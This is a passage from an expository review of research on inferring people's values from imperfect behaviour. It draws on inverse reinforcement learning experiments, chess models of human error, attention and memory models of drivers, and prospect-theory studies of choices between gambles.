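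Known rewards made a difference for two people, the naive and the sophisticated discounter with random errors. The learner with known rewards scored 98.5 and 98.8 per cent on them, against 75.8 and 77.0 for the learner that started near optimal. Assuming a Boltzmann-rational person worked about as well as the near-optimal start, at 77.3 and 74.5. For the other ten people, the near-optimal start scored slightly higher on average than known rewards. Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more.

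This is less surprising because, as Shah and colleagues note, most of their simulated people really were close to optimal, so the assumption behind the near-optimal start was mostly true. The experiments provide little evidence about how well it would work for someone who plans badly.

A neural network also plans imperfectly. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact version of value iteration, the score for the optimal person rose to 98.1 per cent, from 86.9 with known rewards and 88.5 with a near-optimal start and joint training. They concluded that the accuracy lost by using a network is much larger than the benefit of learning the planner. Part of the loss probably came from the network's size, since it ran only ten rounds of updates, which Shah recalled was too few to plan optimally on these grids.

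That conclusion holds only if the exact planner's assumptions are nearly right. For the six people without random errors, the exact planner averaged 96 per cent, better than any learned planner. For the six with random errors it averaged 48 per cent, and for the plain Boltzmann-rational person it scored 8.7 per cent. Its mean over all twelve was 71.9 per cent, well below both learned planners. It also predicted only 24 per cent of actions, the fewest of any method, even for the people whose values it inferred best.

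### From many tasks to many people

Each learner in these experiments had data from thousands of tasks but only one person. A population prior would instead pool people, in the hope that a million who err alike would reveal more than one person can. The argument below extends Shah and colleagues' point about the mirror image from tasks to people, and does not appear in their paper.

Suppose that everybody has exactly the same planner p, which is more than any population prior could promise. Person i has the reward function R_i and behaves as p(R_i). Let g be any invertible relabelling of reward functions, meaning a rule that exchanges them for one another without ever merging two into one. Now describe the population differently. Say that person i has the reward function g(R_i), and that everyone's planner is p∘g⁻¹, which first undoes the relabelling and then plans as p would. For every person,

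(p∘g⁻¹)(g(R_i)) = p(g⁻¹(g(R_i))) = p(R_i)

so the new description fits everyone's behaviour exactly as well as the old one.

Suppose everyone in Alice's town likes either doughnuts, noodles or the café best, and eats at their favourite place. An observer could relabel the doughnut lovers as noodle lovers, the noodle lovers as café lovers and the café lovers as doughnut lovers. The new labels still fit where everyone eats if the shared planner now sends noodle lovers to doughnuts, café lovers to noodles and doughnut lovers to the café. Three tastes allow six relabellings, counting the one that changes nothing, and ten tastes allow 3,628,800. Watching more lunches doesn't help the observer choose among them, because they all fit the behaviour equally well.

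Watching the same people in more environments does not help either, because the planner that maps w and R to p(w, g⁻¹(R)) fits their behaviour in every environment.

Pooling excludes the indifferent planner once two people behave differently in the same situation, because no single indifferent planner can account for both. But the sign flip is the relabelling g(R) = −R, so pooling cannot exclude it, however many people are included. The greedy and anti-greedy planners also remain possible, since each person can be assigned a reward function built from their own behaviour. Assuming a shared planner therefore excludes only one of the three degenerate decompositions that Armstrong and Mindermann singled out. If the observer let each person have a different planner, pooling would not exclude even that one.

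None of this applies if the observer has already narrowed down the planners. Evans and colleagues' formulas for temptation exclude nearly every planner of the form p∘g⁻¹, and when only a few candidates remain, observing more people does help to identify the right one. The Boltzmann rule shows that the restriction matters more than the number of people. In a one-off choice, reversing the sign of every reward and of β leaves behaviour unchanged, so observing more people can't rule out the reversed version unless the observer assumes that β is positive.

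Knowing in advance what people tend to want would also help. An observer who knew that nine in ten students want to meet their deadlines could rule out an interpretation in which nine in ten want to miss them. That knowledge cannot come from the behaviour itself, and it cannot rule out any relabelling that leaves the overall distribution of values unchanged. The sign flip was such a relabelling in Shah and colleagues' grids, where rewards were roughly symmetric. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a way to learn a prior over rewards from many tasks and apply it to new ones. But methods of this kind do not by themselves allow for suboptimal behaviour, as *Supervised Reward Inference* points out.

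### What known rewards settle

Suppose the observer learns that one of the people eating doughnuts likes doughnuts best. Only two of the six relabellings remain, the true one and the one that swaps noodle lovers with café lovers. By itself, a known reward function determines only how the planner treats that reward function. A planner that handled all 7,000 known tasks normally but reversed the sign of every new reward would fit Shah and colleagues' data perfectly. Their learner avoided this planner because Assumption 1, here a preference for simple planners, made the learner treat new rewards like the old ones.

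The researchers knew the rewards because they had written them. With real people, they would have to design tasks where the rewards are known, perhaps by setting a goal, as in a game of chess. Filan mentioned a technique from economics in which experimenters pay people in lottery tickets. If someone prefers a ticket to nothing, and values gambles in proportion to the chance of winning, two tickets are worth twice as much to them as one, however much they value the prize. The experimenter then knows the rewards up to a constant factor. But the proportionality is a normative assumption, because it treats any other attitude to chance as an error.

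Experimenters can sometimes separate values from errors by changing the conditions. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, studied people who aim at a target and fall short. Such a person may expect targets to be near, or may mind overshooting more than undershooting. In simulations, these two explanations were hard to tell apart, and fixing either the belief or the preference at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate.

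Straub and colleagues then simulated people who disliked effort, and varied how clearly these people could see the target. People rely more on their expectations when they see badly, but their dislike of effort stays the same. With 45 trials at each of two levels of clarity, the researchers could estimate both belief and cost well, whereas 90 trials at a single level left the two harder to tell apart. This works because the researchers assume that people combine what they expect with what they see by Bayes' rule. Without such a restriction, the relabelled planners would fit at every level of clarity.

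### What near-competence settles

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumption that people are close to optimal more exact by putting a number on it. It considers several people who share a reward function but differ in skill. For each person, the observer sets an upper bound ε on how far that person falls short of the best possible result, then keeps only the reward functions consistent with every bound.

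A person chooses between two options worth x and 1 − x, and picks the first 80 per cent of the time. The person falls short of the best result by 0.2 if x = 1, and by 0.8 under the mirror image, x = 0. A bound of 0.3 on this shortfall excludes every x below about 0.31, including the mirror image, while a bound of 0.8 excludes nothing. No bound can exclude x = 0.5, because the options are then equally good and the shortfall is zero. Kim and colleagues recognise this problem and need further conditions to remove such uninformative rewards.

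Adding people can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied people can narrow it to rewards under which the best policy is optimal, even if none of those people is close to optimal. But the bound assumed for each person has to be true. Suppose a second person also values only the first option, so that x = 1, but chooses it 10 per cent of the time. If the observer assumes the same bound of 0.3 for this person, their behaviour implies that x is at most 0.67. The observer has overestimated this person's competence and so excluded the true value for both people.

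The planner still matters when experts share a reward function. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study such experts when they plan different distances ahead. Not knowing the experts' discount factors enlarges the set of reward functions that fit their behaviour.

### Towards a prior over planners

Shah and colleagues suggested as future work that a system could acquire a prior over planners by *meta-learning*, or learning from many related problems how to approach a new one. It would learn how people's planning varies, then infer a new person's kind of planner from their behaviour. Later researchers have built several similar systems.

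*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) comes close in that its model can learn which mistakes a person tends to repeat. The model starts with a prior over whole policies rather than single actions, so that someone who makes a mistake once is likely to make it again, and updates that prior from the person's actions during a single episode. It predicted people's behaviour and collaborated with them as well as models that imitate human data did, while using far less human data. But it was built for these tasks, which do not require separating a person's errors from their values.

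Studies of real people tend to fix the planner's form in advance. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, analysed 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their planner looks a limited number of steps ahead, and the number depends on the situation. It correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of actions at the crossing and 71.8 per cent on the highway, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard planner with unlimited foresight. A simple imitation model with no reward function did better than both, at 68.9 and 79.4 per cent.

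The better planner barely changed the inferred rewards. The rewards inferred with the two planners correlated at about 0.75 for the crossing and 0.86 for the highway, not far below the 0.80 to 0.88 between repeated runs of the same method. So the gain in prediction is little evidence that the inferred rewards are closer to what these people valued.

*Supervised Reward Inference* describes a network that infers rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner, after training on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The network came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, so the loss from approximate planning no longer looks like a serious obstacle. As the training data grows without limit, its inferences also become the best possible on average. The people who later use the system must behave like those in the training data, but nobody has to know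 what their errors are.

In the earlier example, the students behave identically, although only four in five wanted to submit on time. If submitting on time was worth 1 to those who wanted to and −1 to the rest, a network that minimises squared error will estimate its value as 0.6 for every student (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1), which is wrong for all of them.

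## Chess and driving: measuring planning errors when the goal is known

In chess, researchers come close to knowing real people's rewards. Nearly everyone who plays a rated game wants to win it, so an observer can assume that goal and study the errors. Chess programs play far better than any human, so researchers can use them to judge moves. People also play billions of recorded games online each year.

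*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) measures errors with Stockfish, a leading chess program. The paper uses the results of real games to convert Stockfish's evaluation of each position into a probability of winning. It defines a *blunder* as a move that lowers this probability by at least ten percentage points.

Calling such a move an error still assumes something about what the player wanted. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) left out the fastest games because people make more mistakes in them, sometimes on purpose, to avoid running out of time. The definition counts these deliberate mistakes as blunders, along with traps that would fail against Stockfish but usually work against people.

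### What the population predicts

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict the move a person will make rather than the best move. They trained each network on 12 million games from the website Lichess between players of similar strength. The ratings ran from 1100 to 1900, on a scale where a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75 per cent of the time. For testing, they excluded each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

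Each network was best at predicting the moves of players rated close to those it had learned from. The one trained on 1100-rated players predicted up to 50.8 per cent of moves, and the one trained on 1900-rated players up to 52.9 per cent. Depth-limited versions of Stockfish predicted 33 to 41 per cent. Leela, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, predicted 46 per cent at most.

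These figures include good moves, which are easier to predict than bad ones. To study errors alone, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained another network on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. On a test set that was half blunders, it predicted with 67.7 per cent accuracy whether the next move would be a blunder, using only the position. Adding information such as the players' ratings and remaining time raised this to 71.7 per cent. For positions that more than ten people had faced, a network predicted with 76.9 per cent accuracy whether over a tenth of those people had blundered. It had no information about who was playing, so the blunders must come partly from positions that mislead people in general.

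Later versions of Maia predict more moves correctly. Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. It was trained on 169 million games, according to *Otter* (2026). *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared all three models on the same 884,049 positions. Maia predicted 51.6 per cent of moves, Maia-2 52.0 per cent and Maia-3 57.1 per cent. Maia-3 also takes the previous seven positions as input, which substantially improved its predictions, probably because they show what the player was planning.

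Players' moves also depend on the clock. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network that uses clock information to help predict human moves. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were almost out of time. Scrambling the clock information removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points. Some of the error that appears random when a model leaves out the clock is therefore a common response to time pressure.

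### What is personal

McIlroy-Young and colleagues started with the Maia network for 1900-rated players and trained a separate copy further on the games of each of 400 people. The table compares each personal network with the original Maia network trained for the rating closest to that player's.

| Games by the player | Moves predicted by the nearest Maia (%) | Moves predicted by the personal network (%) |
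|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| 5,000 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| 10,000 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| 20,000 | 52.4 | 56.4 |
| 40,000 | 52.8 | 58.0 |

Training the network on an individual player's games made predictions worse when only 1,000 games were available, probably because the network fitted chance patterns in the small sample. With 40,000 games, this training improved predictions by more than five points.

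The personal networks could also identify people. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, the researchers picked the player whose network predicted the most moves, and were right 98.3 per cent of the time. When they used only blunders, accuracy rose slightly, to 98.9 per cent. People's mistakes are evidently distinctive, but this doesn't mean that they are mostly personal, because a small personal element is enough to identify someone if there is enough data. Suppose that 100 games contain 3,000 moves, and that the right network predicts 55 per cent of them and a wrong one 50 per cent. The right network then predicts about 150 more moves than the wrong one, a gap of more than five standard deviations.

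Few people have played thousands of games, but Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, found a way to personalise predictions from only 20. They first adapted Maia-2 to a set of frequent players of every strength, called prototypes. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes who play most similarly, and the personal model starts from a weighted average of them. With 20 games, this raised accuracy from 51.5 to 53.2 per cent, while adjusting Maia-2 directly raised it to only 51.9 per cent. Predictions were worse when the prototypes came from only one part of the skill range.

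The gain was smallest for the strongest players. In a simpler version that started from the player's rating and used about 2,500 games, accuracy rose from 50.1 to 52.3 per cent for players rated up to 1600, from 51.6 to 53.8 per cent for those between 1600 and 2000, and from 53.6 to 54.8 per cent for those above 2000.

Identity seems to matter even less among the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combined Maia-3 with a chess engine's evaluations of the most likely moves. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, this raised the accuracy of move predictions from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent, and adding a description of the individual's style raised it by another 0.2 points. But the description was only 32 numbers long, and retraining a whole network might improve accuracy more.

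Chess models allow a rough split between the shared and personal parts of club players' errors. Leela, which has no model of human error, predicts at most 46 per cent of their moves. Maia, which models patterns shared across players, predicts about seven percentage points more, and fitting it to a very long record of one player's games adds about five more. The personal part is clearly not negligible, though the proportions are approximate because the figures come from different tests and some of the gains may reflect preferences between equally good moves, which are not errors.

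The remaining 42 per cent of moves do not necessarily contain more personal error. Tang and colleagues note that a player will not always make the same move in the same position. If someone plays one move 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, no model can predict more than 60 per cent of those choices. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the use of move accuracy as a measure because it ignores this variability.

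The success with prototypes is encouraging for a population prior because it suggests that even personal habits resemble other people's. A prior over many kinds of player could therefore do better than one built around the average player at each rating.

### Inferring how far a player thinks ahead

Maia can predict an error without explaining it. An explanation would be more useful outside chess, where the board positions that Maia has learned about never occur. Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, explain errors as the result of stopping too soon. They suppose that a person runs a planning algorithm which improves its answer step by step, and that the person has a limited budget of steps, b. The probability of an action is then

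P(a|s) = Σ P(b)·P(a|s,b)

where P(a|s,b) is the probability that someone who stops after b steps takes action a in situation s. The observer learns from behaviour how likely each budget is.

This predicts different errors from the Boltzmann rule. Suppose that capturing a pawn loses the queen. A Boltzmann-rational player rarely captures the pawn, because the loss is large whether it comes on the next move or four moves later. A player with a small budget avoids the immediate loss but misses the later one. If players with a small budget miss the later loss 80 per cent of the time and players with a large budget miss it 10 per cent of the time, seeing a player miss it once multiplies the odds that the player has a small budget by eight.

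Jacob and colleagues tested their model on chess moves, on routes and on what people meant by ambiguous descriptions. It predicted behaviour at least as well as Boltzmann models, and the budgets it inferred correlated with measures such as players' skill. In the route task, the observer didn't know the destination and had to infer it together with the budget, which is closer to the problem of inferring values.

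However, a strong chess program that stops early is a poor model of a weak player. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Stockfish matched 35.4 per cent of the moves of 1900-rated players when it looked 5 moves deep, and 41.1 per cent at a depth of 15. The strongest versions also best predicted players of almost every other level, although they played far better than those players. Adding search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

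Carlson's results suggest a way to reconcile these findings. His system uses Maia-3 to list 16 moves that a person might consider, and the engine evaluates only those. The improvement was largest where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. Strong players seem to notice a few plausible moves and then calculate. If so, a planning budget describes them well only when combined with a model of which moves they notice.

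### Choosing what to notice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model what drivers notice. A driver who is overtaking needs to think about the car in front and any car in the passing lane, but can ignore one parked beside the road. Considering more objects can lead to a better plan, but it also takes mental effort. If C is the set of objects that the driver considers, its value is

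V(C) − |C|

V(C) is the reward the driver will collect on average in the real situation by following the best plan for a world containing only the objects in C. |C| is the number of those objects, so each one adds a point of effort.

Drivers may also have habits of attention that don't depend on the current task. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice everywhere, while someone from southern California may overlook it. Banerjee and colleagues add a bias term for this and make the choice probabilistic:

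P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ·nᵢ(C))

Here nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in the set. The driver is more likely to notice objects of type i if λᵢ is positive, and more likely to ignore them if it is negative.

They tested whether an observer could recover these biases in a small grid world. Drivers earned 100 points for reaching the destination, lost 100 for hitting a parked car, which ended the trip, and lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Driving on ice carried no penalty, but the car had a 40 per cent chance of slipping sideways. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver made five trips in each of 25 scenarios. The observer knew the rewards and looked for the biases that made each driver's 125 trips most likely.

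The estimates for cones and ice closely matched the true biases, with a high R² (the share of variation in the true biases that the estimates account for). R² was lower for parked cars. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the value of the plan outweighing the bias when ignoring an object would be disastrous.

The formula shows how. Suppose a parked car blocks the driver's path. Ignoring it means losing the 100 points for arriving and another 100 for the crash, so V is about 200 points higher if the driver considers the car. After subtracting one point of effort, the log-odds of considering it are

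199 + λ

which is between 149 and 249 for every bias in the test. All these drivers notice the car practically every time, so their behaviour reveals nothing about λ. If instead a cone is in the way, and driving around it saves 8 points overall, the log-odds are 7 + λ. A driver with no bias almost always notices the cone, and one with a bias of −20 almost never does.

This matters for a population prior because high stakes can hide a bias completely, and the same bias may appear where the consequences of inattention are less serious or harder to foresee. An observer who has only seen the driver among parked cars can't tell whether the bias exists.

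Banerjee and colleagues also tested an observer whose model leaves out attention. They simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice, and had the observer explain the trips using only random errors, discounting and an extra reward for driving on ice between cones. Even the best fit was poor. The biased driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly avoided the second one, and sometimes never reached the destination. In this case the wrong explanation could be detected from the behaviour, although a more flexible reward function could have fitted better.

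The method also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving from each. They drove in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. The other vehicles followed the paths of real traffic, but a trained program drove the car under study. The results show that behaviour contains enough information to reveal attentional biases if people choose what to notice in this way, but not whether people do.

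### Memory and foresight

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models forgetting in a similar way. In its example, someone looking for a misplaced phone checks several unlikely rooms. The search looks irrational to anyone who knows where the phone was last, but makes sense given what the person remembers. In the model, memories of past observations change over time, and the person makes good decisions based on the corrupted memories.

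Zhu and colleagues tested this in a maze where an agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching one. The observer tracked both the agent's current beliefs and its rate of memory decay, and recovered the rate from fewer than 100 steps. But the agents were simulated, and the observer knew the layout of the maze and the general form of the forgetting.

Kim and colleagues studied real people in the road-crossing and overtaking tasks described earlier. At the crossing, people appeared to plan less far ahead when a vehicle was near than when they were off the road. On the highway, they appeared to plan further ahead when a car was in front of them.

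### Why people might share these limits

Resource rationality treats the mind as making good use of limited time, memory and attention. This gives a reason to expect people to make similar planning errors, since they have broadly similar brains and should economise in similar ways. A researcher could then derive many biases from a few limits on these resources instead of listing them one by one, which would give a much narrower prior. Kim and colleagues cite some supporting evidence: people plan less deeply under time pressure, and they tend to stop exploring a line of action once it leads to a large loss.

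Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals match what evolution selected for. Evolution may have made people's minds efficient for survival and reproduction rather than for their own goals. Alice, for example, set out for the vegetarian café and ended up eating a doughnut. Sugar may catch her attention because it helped her ancestors survive. An observer who assumes that her attention serves her own goals would conclude that she values doughnuts more than she does.

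The best reply is probably that a resource-rational model doesn't have to mention evolution's goals. In Banerjee and colleagues' formula, V measures success at the driver's own task. Our ancestors did not evolve to overtake on motorways, so if people attend to the right cars, they must have learned to do so while pursuing their current goals. Researchers can also test the theory wherever they know the goal.

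This reply works best for practised skills. The formula assumes that drivers act as if they knew how much worse their plan would be if it left out a given object, which they can learn only from experience. Drivers and chess players get frequent, clear feedback. Someone choosing a career or a spouse gets very little, and has less chance to correct an inherited habit that works against their own aims. The bias term λ can represent such habits, but then the observer has to find out what they are, and the theory no longer predicts them.

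### Do the errors carry over?

To use these findings in a population prior, an observer has to assume that people make similar errors when nobody knows their goals. The evidence is mixed on whether errors are similar even between tasks with known goals.

Within chess, predictions get worse when conditions change, even when the same kinds of people are playing with the same goal. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on games with 3 to 8 minutes per player, and left out moves made after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds. The network in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* predicted moves slightly better than Maia-3 under those conditions. Its lead grew when the test included time trouble, and more than doubled again when it included faster games.

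Measurements of individuals also generalise poorly. Kim and colleagues note that laboratory estimates of traits such as impulsivity often change between sessions and correlate weakly with questionnaires. More realistic tasks may do better. Kim and colleagues cite a study of the highway task in which performance tracked self-reported impulsivity more closely than traditional laboratory measures did.

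Their results show that a trait can look different in different tasks. On the highway, more impulsive people increased their foresight more than others did when there was a car in front (a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for task score). At the crossing, they seemed to reduce their foresight more than others did when a vehicle was near (−0.25, which could be chance). In both tasks they seemed to exaggerate what everyone did, which meant looking further ahead on the highway and less far ahead at the crossing. An observer who learned at the crossing that impulsive people become short-sighted near traffic would have been wrong on the highway. The highway measure was also unstable, since repeated training runs often ranked the same people differently.

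Researchers could run more tests of this kind. For example, they could pay students to finish an essay by a certain date, measure how much the students underestimate the work, and use the result to interpret deadlines the students set for themselves. If a student misses both kinds of deadline by a similar amount, the same planning error is probably responsible. If the student meets every paid deadline but misses every self-imposed one, the student may plan less carefully without a reward, or may never have cared much about the self-imposed deadlines. Researchers can't tell which from the paid essays, because those only show how the student plans when the goal is to be paid.

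## Choices between gambles: how widely the pattern is shared and whether it is an error

A chess player wants to win, so a move that lowers the chance of winning is a mistake. Choices between gambles have no such standard. Someone who takes $20 for sure over a 90 per cent chance of $25 gives up $2.50 on average, but may be happy to pay that much to avoid the risk. After decades of research by psychologists and economists, people's departures from maximising the average payoff are among the best documented patterns in the study of behaviour. An observer could easily write these departures into a population prior, but would then have to decide whether they are errors.

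### Prospect theory

The standard description is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It has two parts. A *value function* converts each amount of money won or lost into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x
v(−x) = −2.25 · x^0.88 for a loss of x

Because the exponent is below 1, the second $100 adds less than the first. Loss aversion enters as the factor of 2.25.

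A *weighting function* converts each probability into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. This raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. A 10 per cent chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.19, and a 90 per cent chance gets 0.71. All these numbers are median estimates from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment with 25 graduate students.

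For such a person, the value of a 90 per cent chance of $25 is the weight times the value of $25, or 0.71 × 25^0.88 ≈ 12.1. A sure payment of about $17 has the same value, so the person would swap the gamble for any sure amount above that, although the gamble pays $22.50 on average. The same calculation for three other gambles gives the "fourfold pattern".

| Gamble | Average payoff | Worth to the person | Attitude to risk |
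|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $16.99 | Avoids it |
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 | Seeks it |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.71 | Seeks it |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.34 | Avoids it |

The person buys lottery tickets and insurance, though both cost more than they pay out on average. Loss aversion appears when a gamble mixes possible gains and losses. With these numbers, the person refuses to risk losing $10 on a coin flip unless they could win about $27.

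### How many people fit the description

Kahneman and Tversky's original evidence was 20 choices between two options, which they grouped into 13 contrasts. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues put the same questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies (*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, 2020). The results replicated for 94 per cent of the questions and 12 of the 13 contrasts, and for all of them in some countries. Some effects were weaker than in the original.

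This is strong evidence about groups, but it doesn't establish how many individuals show the pattern. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose the safe option in one problem and 65 per cent choose the risky option in its partner. Both majorities match prospect theory's predictions, yet as few as 35 per cent of people may have made both choices. Ruggeri and colleagues also point to variation between countries and within individuals.

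Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010), in *Risk and Rationality*, used a *finite mixture model* to classify individuals by how they chose between gambles. The model assumes that the population contains a few types of people. It estimates how each type behaves and how common it is, then calculates the probability that each person belongs to each type. They fitted it to two Swiss data sets and one Chinese, in which people made many choices with real gains and losses. In all three, about 80 per cent of people distorted probabilities in the way prospect theory describes, some more strongly than others. The other 20 per cent treated probabilities almost exactly as stated and more or less maximised their average payoff.

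Bruhin and colleagues could assign nearly every person to one type with a probability close to 1. Because the types predict different behaviour, an observer who began with the wrong proportions of the two types would still classify people correctly after enough choices, as long as the prior included both types.

The evidence on loss aversion is less uniform. Kahneman and Tversky's 20 questions highlighted six departures from standard theory, but loss aversion was not one of them, so the replication provides little evidence about it. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) measured it in three representative surveys of the US population, with 3,000 participants in total and real money at stake. About half of the participants were *loss tolerant*, meaning that they accepted gambles that included a possible loss and had a negative average payoff. Earlier studies,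 mostly of students and other laboratory volunteers, had found that 70 to 90 per cent of people were loss averse, and experts expected the same.

Education probably explains part of the gap, since Chapman and colleagues found that loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability. They also found that loss-tolerant people were more likely to have gambled recently and to have suffered financial shocks. People's loss aversion was about as stable over time as their ordinary risk aversion, and it predicted their behaviour outside the survey better. The differences in loss aversion are therefore unlikely to be just noise in the answers, though they could still reflect a lasting error rather than a preference.

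### What a prior built on students gets wrong

The harm done by a student sample depends on how the observer uses it. If the observer takes only the proportions of loss-averse and loss-tolerant people from it, each person's own choices will soon correct the mistake.

The mistake matters much more if the observer concludes that everybody is loss averse and fixes the factor at 2.25. Consider someone who accepts a coin flip that wins $8 or loses $10. Say that this person really cares equally about a dollar gained and a dollar lost, but tends to overlook losses when choosing. The observer thinks that the person exaggerates losses by 2.25, so that the $10 loss felt like one of $22.50, and the person accepted anyway. To explain this, the observer has to conclude that a dollar gained matters at least 2.8 times as much to the person as a dollar lost (22.5/8). (This leaves out the curve of the value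 function, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

An assistant that then removed the supposed loss aversion would accept coin flips that win $4 or lose $10, because 4 × 2.8 is more than 10. The person needed protection from bad gambles, but correcting for a common bias would lead the assistant to take worse ones on their behalf. On Chapman and colleagues' figures, this can happen to about half of American adults.

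### Taking the risk out of a gamble

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) investigated whether people choose between gambles as they do because they dislike risk or because they make mistakes.

His participants saw sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. In the other version, which he calls a *deterministic mirror*, it opened all the boxes and paid the average. Participants valued each set of boxes by choosing between it and a list of sure amounts that rose in steps of $1. The mirror in this example pays $22.50 for certain, so valuing it at any other amount can only lose money, whatever the person feels about risk.

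In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. The fourfold pattern appeared in both and was about 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong in the mirrors. To measure it, Oprea filled half the boxes with a loss of $10 and asked how much the other half had to contain before people preferred the boxes to nothing. Someone who requires $16 in the mirror version has turned down a set with $14 in half the boxes and −$10 in the other half, which pays $2 for certain.

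People who showed the pattern strongly in lotteries also tended to show it strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Oprea classified 82 per cent of participants as showing it in mirrors, and only 14 per cent as showing it in lotteries alone, which is what a genuine taste about risk would produce. He concluded that the pattern consists largely of mistakes people make when something is hard to value, and that economists should ignore it when judging what is good for people. In his view, people may have real preferences about risk, but their valuations of lotteries do not reliably reveal them.

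*Decisions Under Uncertainty as Bayesian Inference on Choice Options* (Vieider, 2024) offers one explanation of how such mistakes could arise. In this model, people perceive the numbers in a gamble imprecisely and combine what they perceive with what they expected. If someone gives 60 per cent of the weight to the stated probability and 40 per cent to an expectation of one half, they treat a 10 per cent chance as 26 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 74 per cent. This error is resource-rational, but the person would presumably still want an assistant to use the true probability.

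Mirrors, like chess games, are tasks with a known goal, so Oprea's argument also depends on errors carrying over to tasks where the goal is unknown. His data give some reason for caution. Replacing the list of sure amounts with another standard procedure changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. With students and five times the incentives, loss aversion in mirrors fell to 54 per cent of its strength in lotteries.

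### Were the participants confused?

The main objection is that many participants did not understand the mirrors. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75 per cent of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25 per cent, the median person valued mirrors at exactly the amount the mirrors paid out, and valued lotteries much as prospect theory predicts.

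Uri Simonsohn, one of the four authors, explained on the blog Data Colada how carelessness could imitate the fourfold pattern. Suppose that half of the participants answer correctly and half pick a number between $0 and $25 at random. On average, they will value the mirror that pays $2.50 at about $7.50 and the one that pays $22.50 at about $17.50. The small one looks overvalued and the large one undervalued, though nobody has a systematic bias. In another sign of carelessness, about 21 per cent of participants valued some prospect above a plainly better one, such as 10 per cent of $25 above 90 per cent of $25, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

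Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the result depends on using the median. Among people who made no comprehension errors, the mean valuation of mirrors still departed from the correct amount in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about three quarters of individual errors were in that direction. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors was about as strong as before. He also argued that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules. Errors on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first question to the last, and only 10 per cent of participants consistently answered as if a mirror were a lottery.

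The mean and median differ because at least half of the valuations by people who understood the task showed no bias towards prospect theory, while a minority were wrong and shifted the mean. The direction of those errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who picks a value at random for a mirror that pays $2.50, on a scale up to $25, will pick one that is too high nine times out of ten. Oprea could accept this, since he counts hasty and inattentive answers among the responses to complexity. The remaining disagreement is over whether people were as careless in the earlier experiments on which prospect theory rests, and the rates of incoherent answers suggest that they were not.

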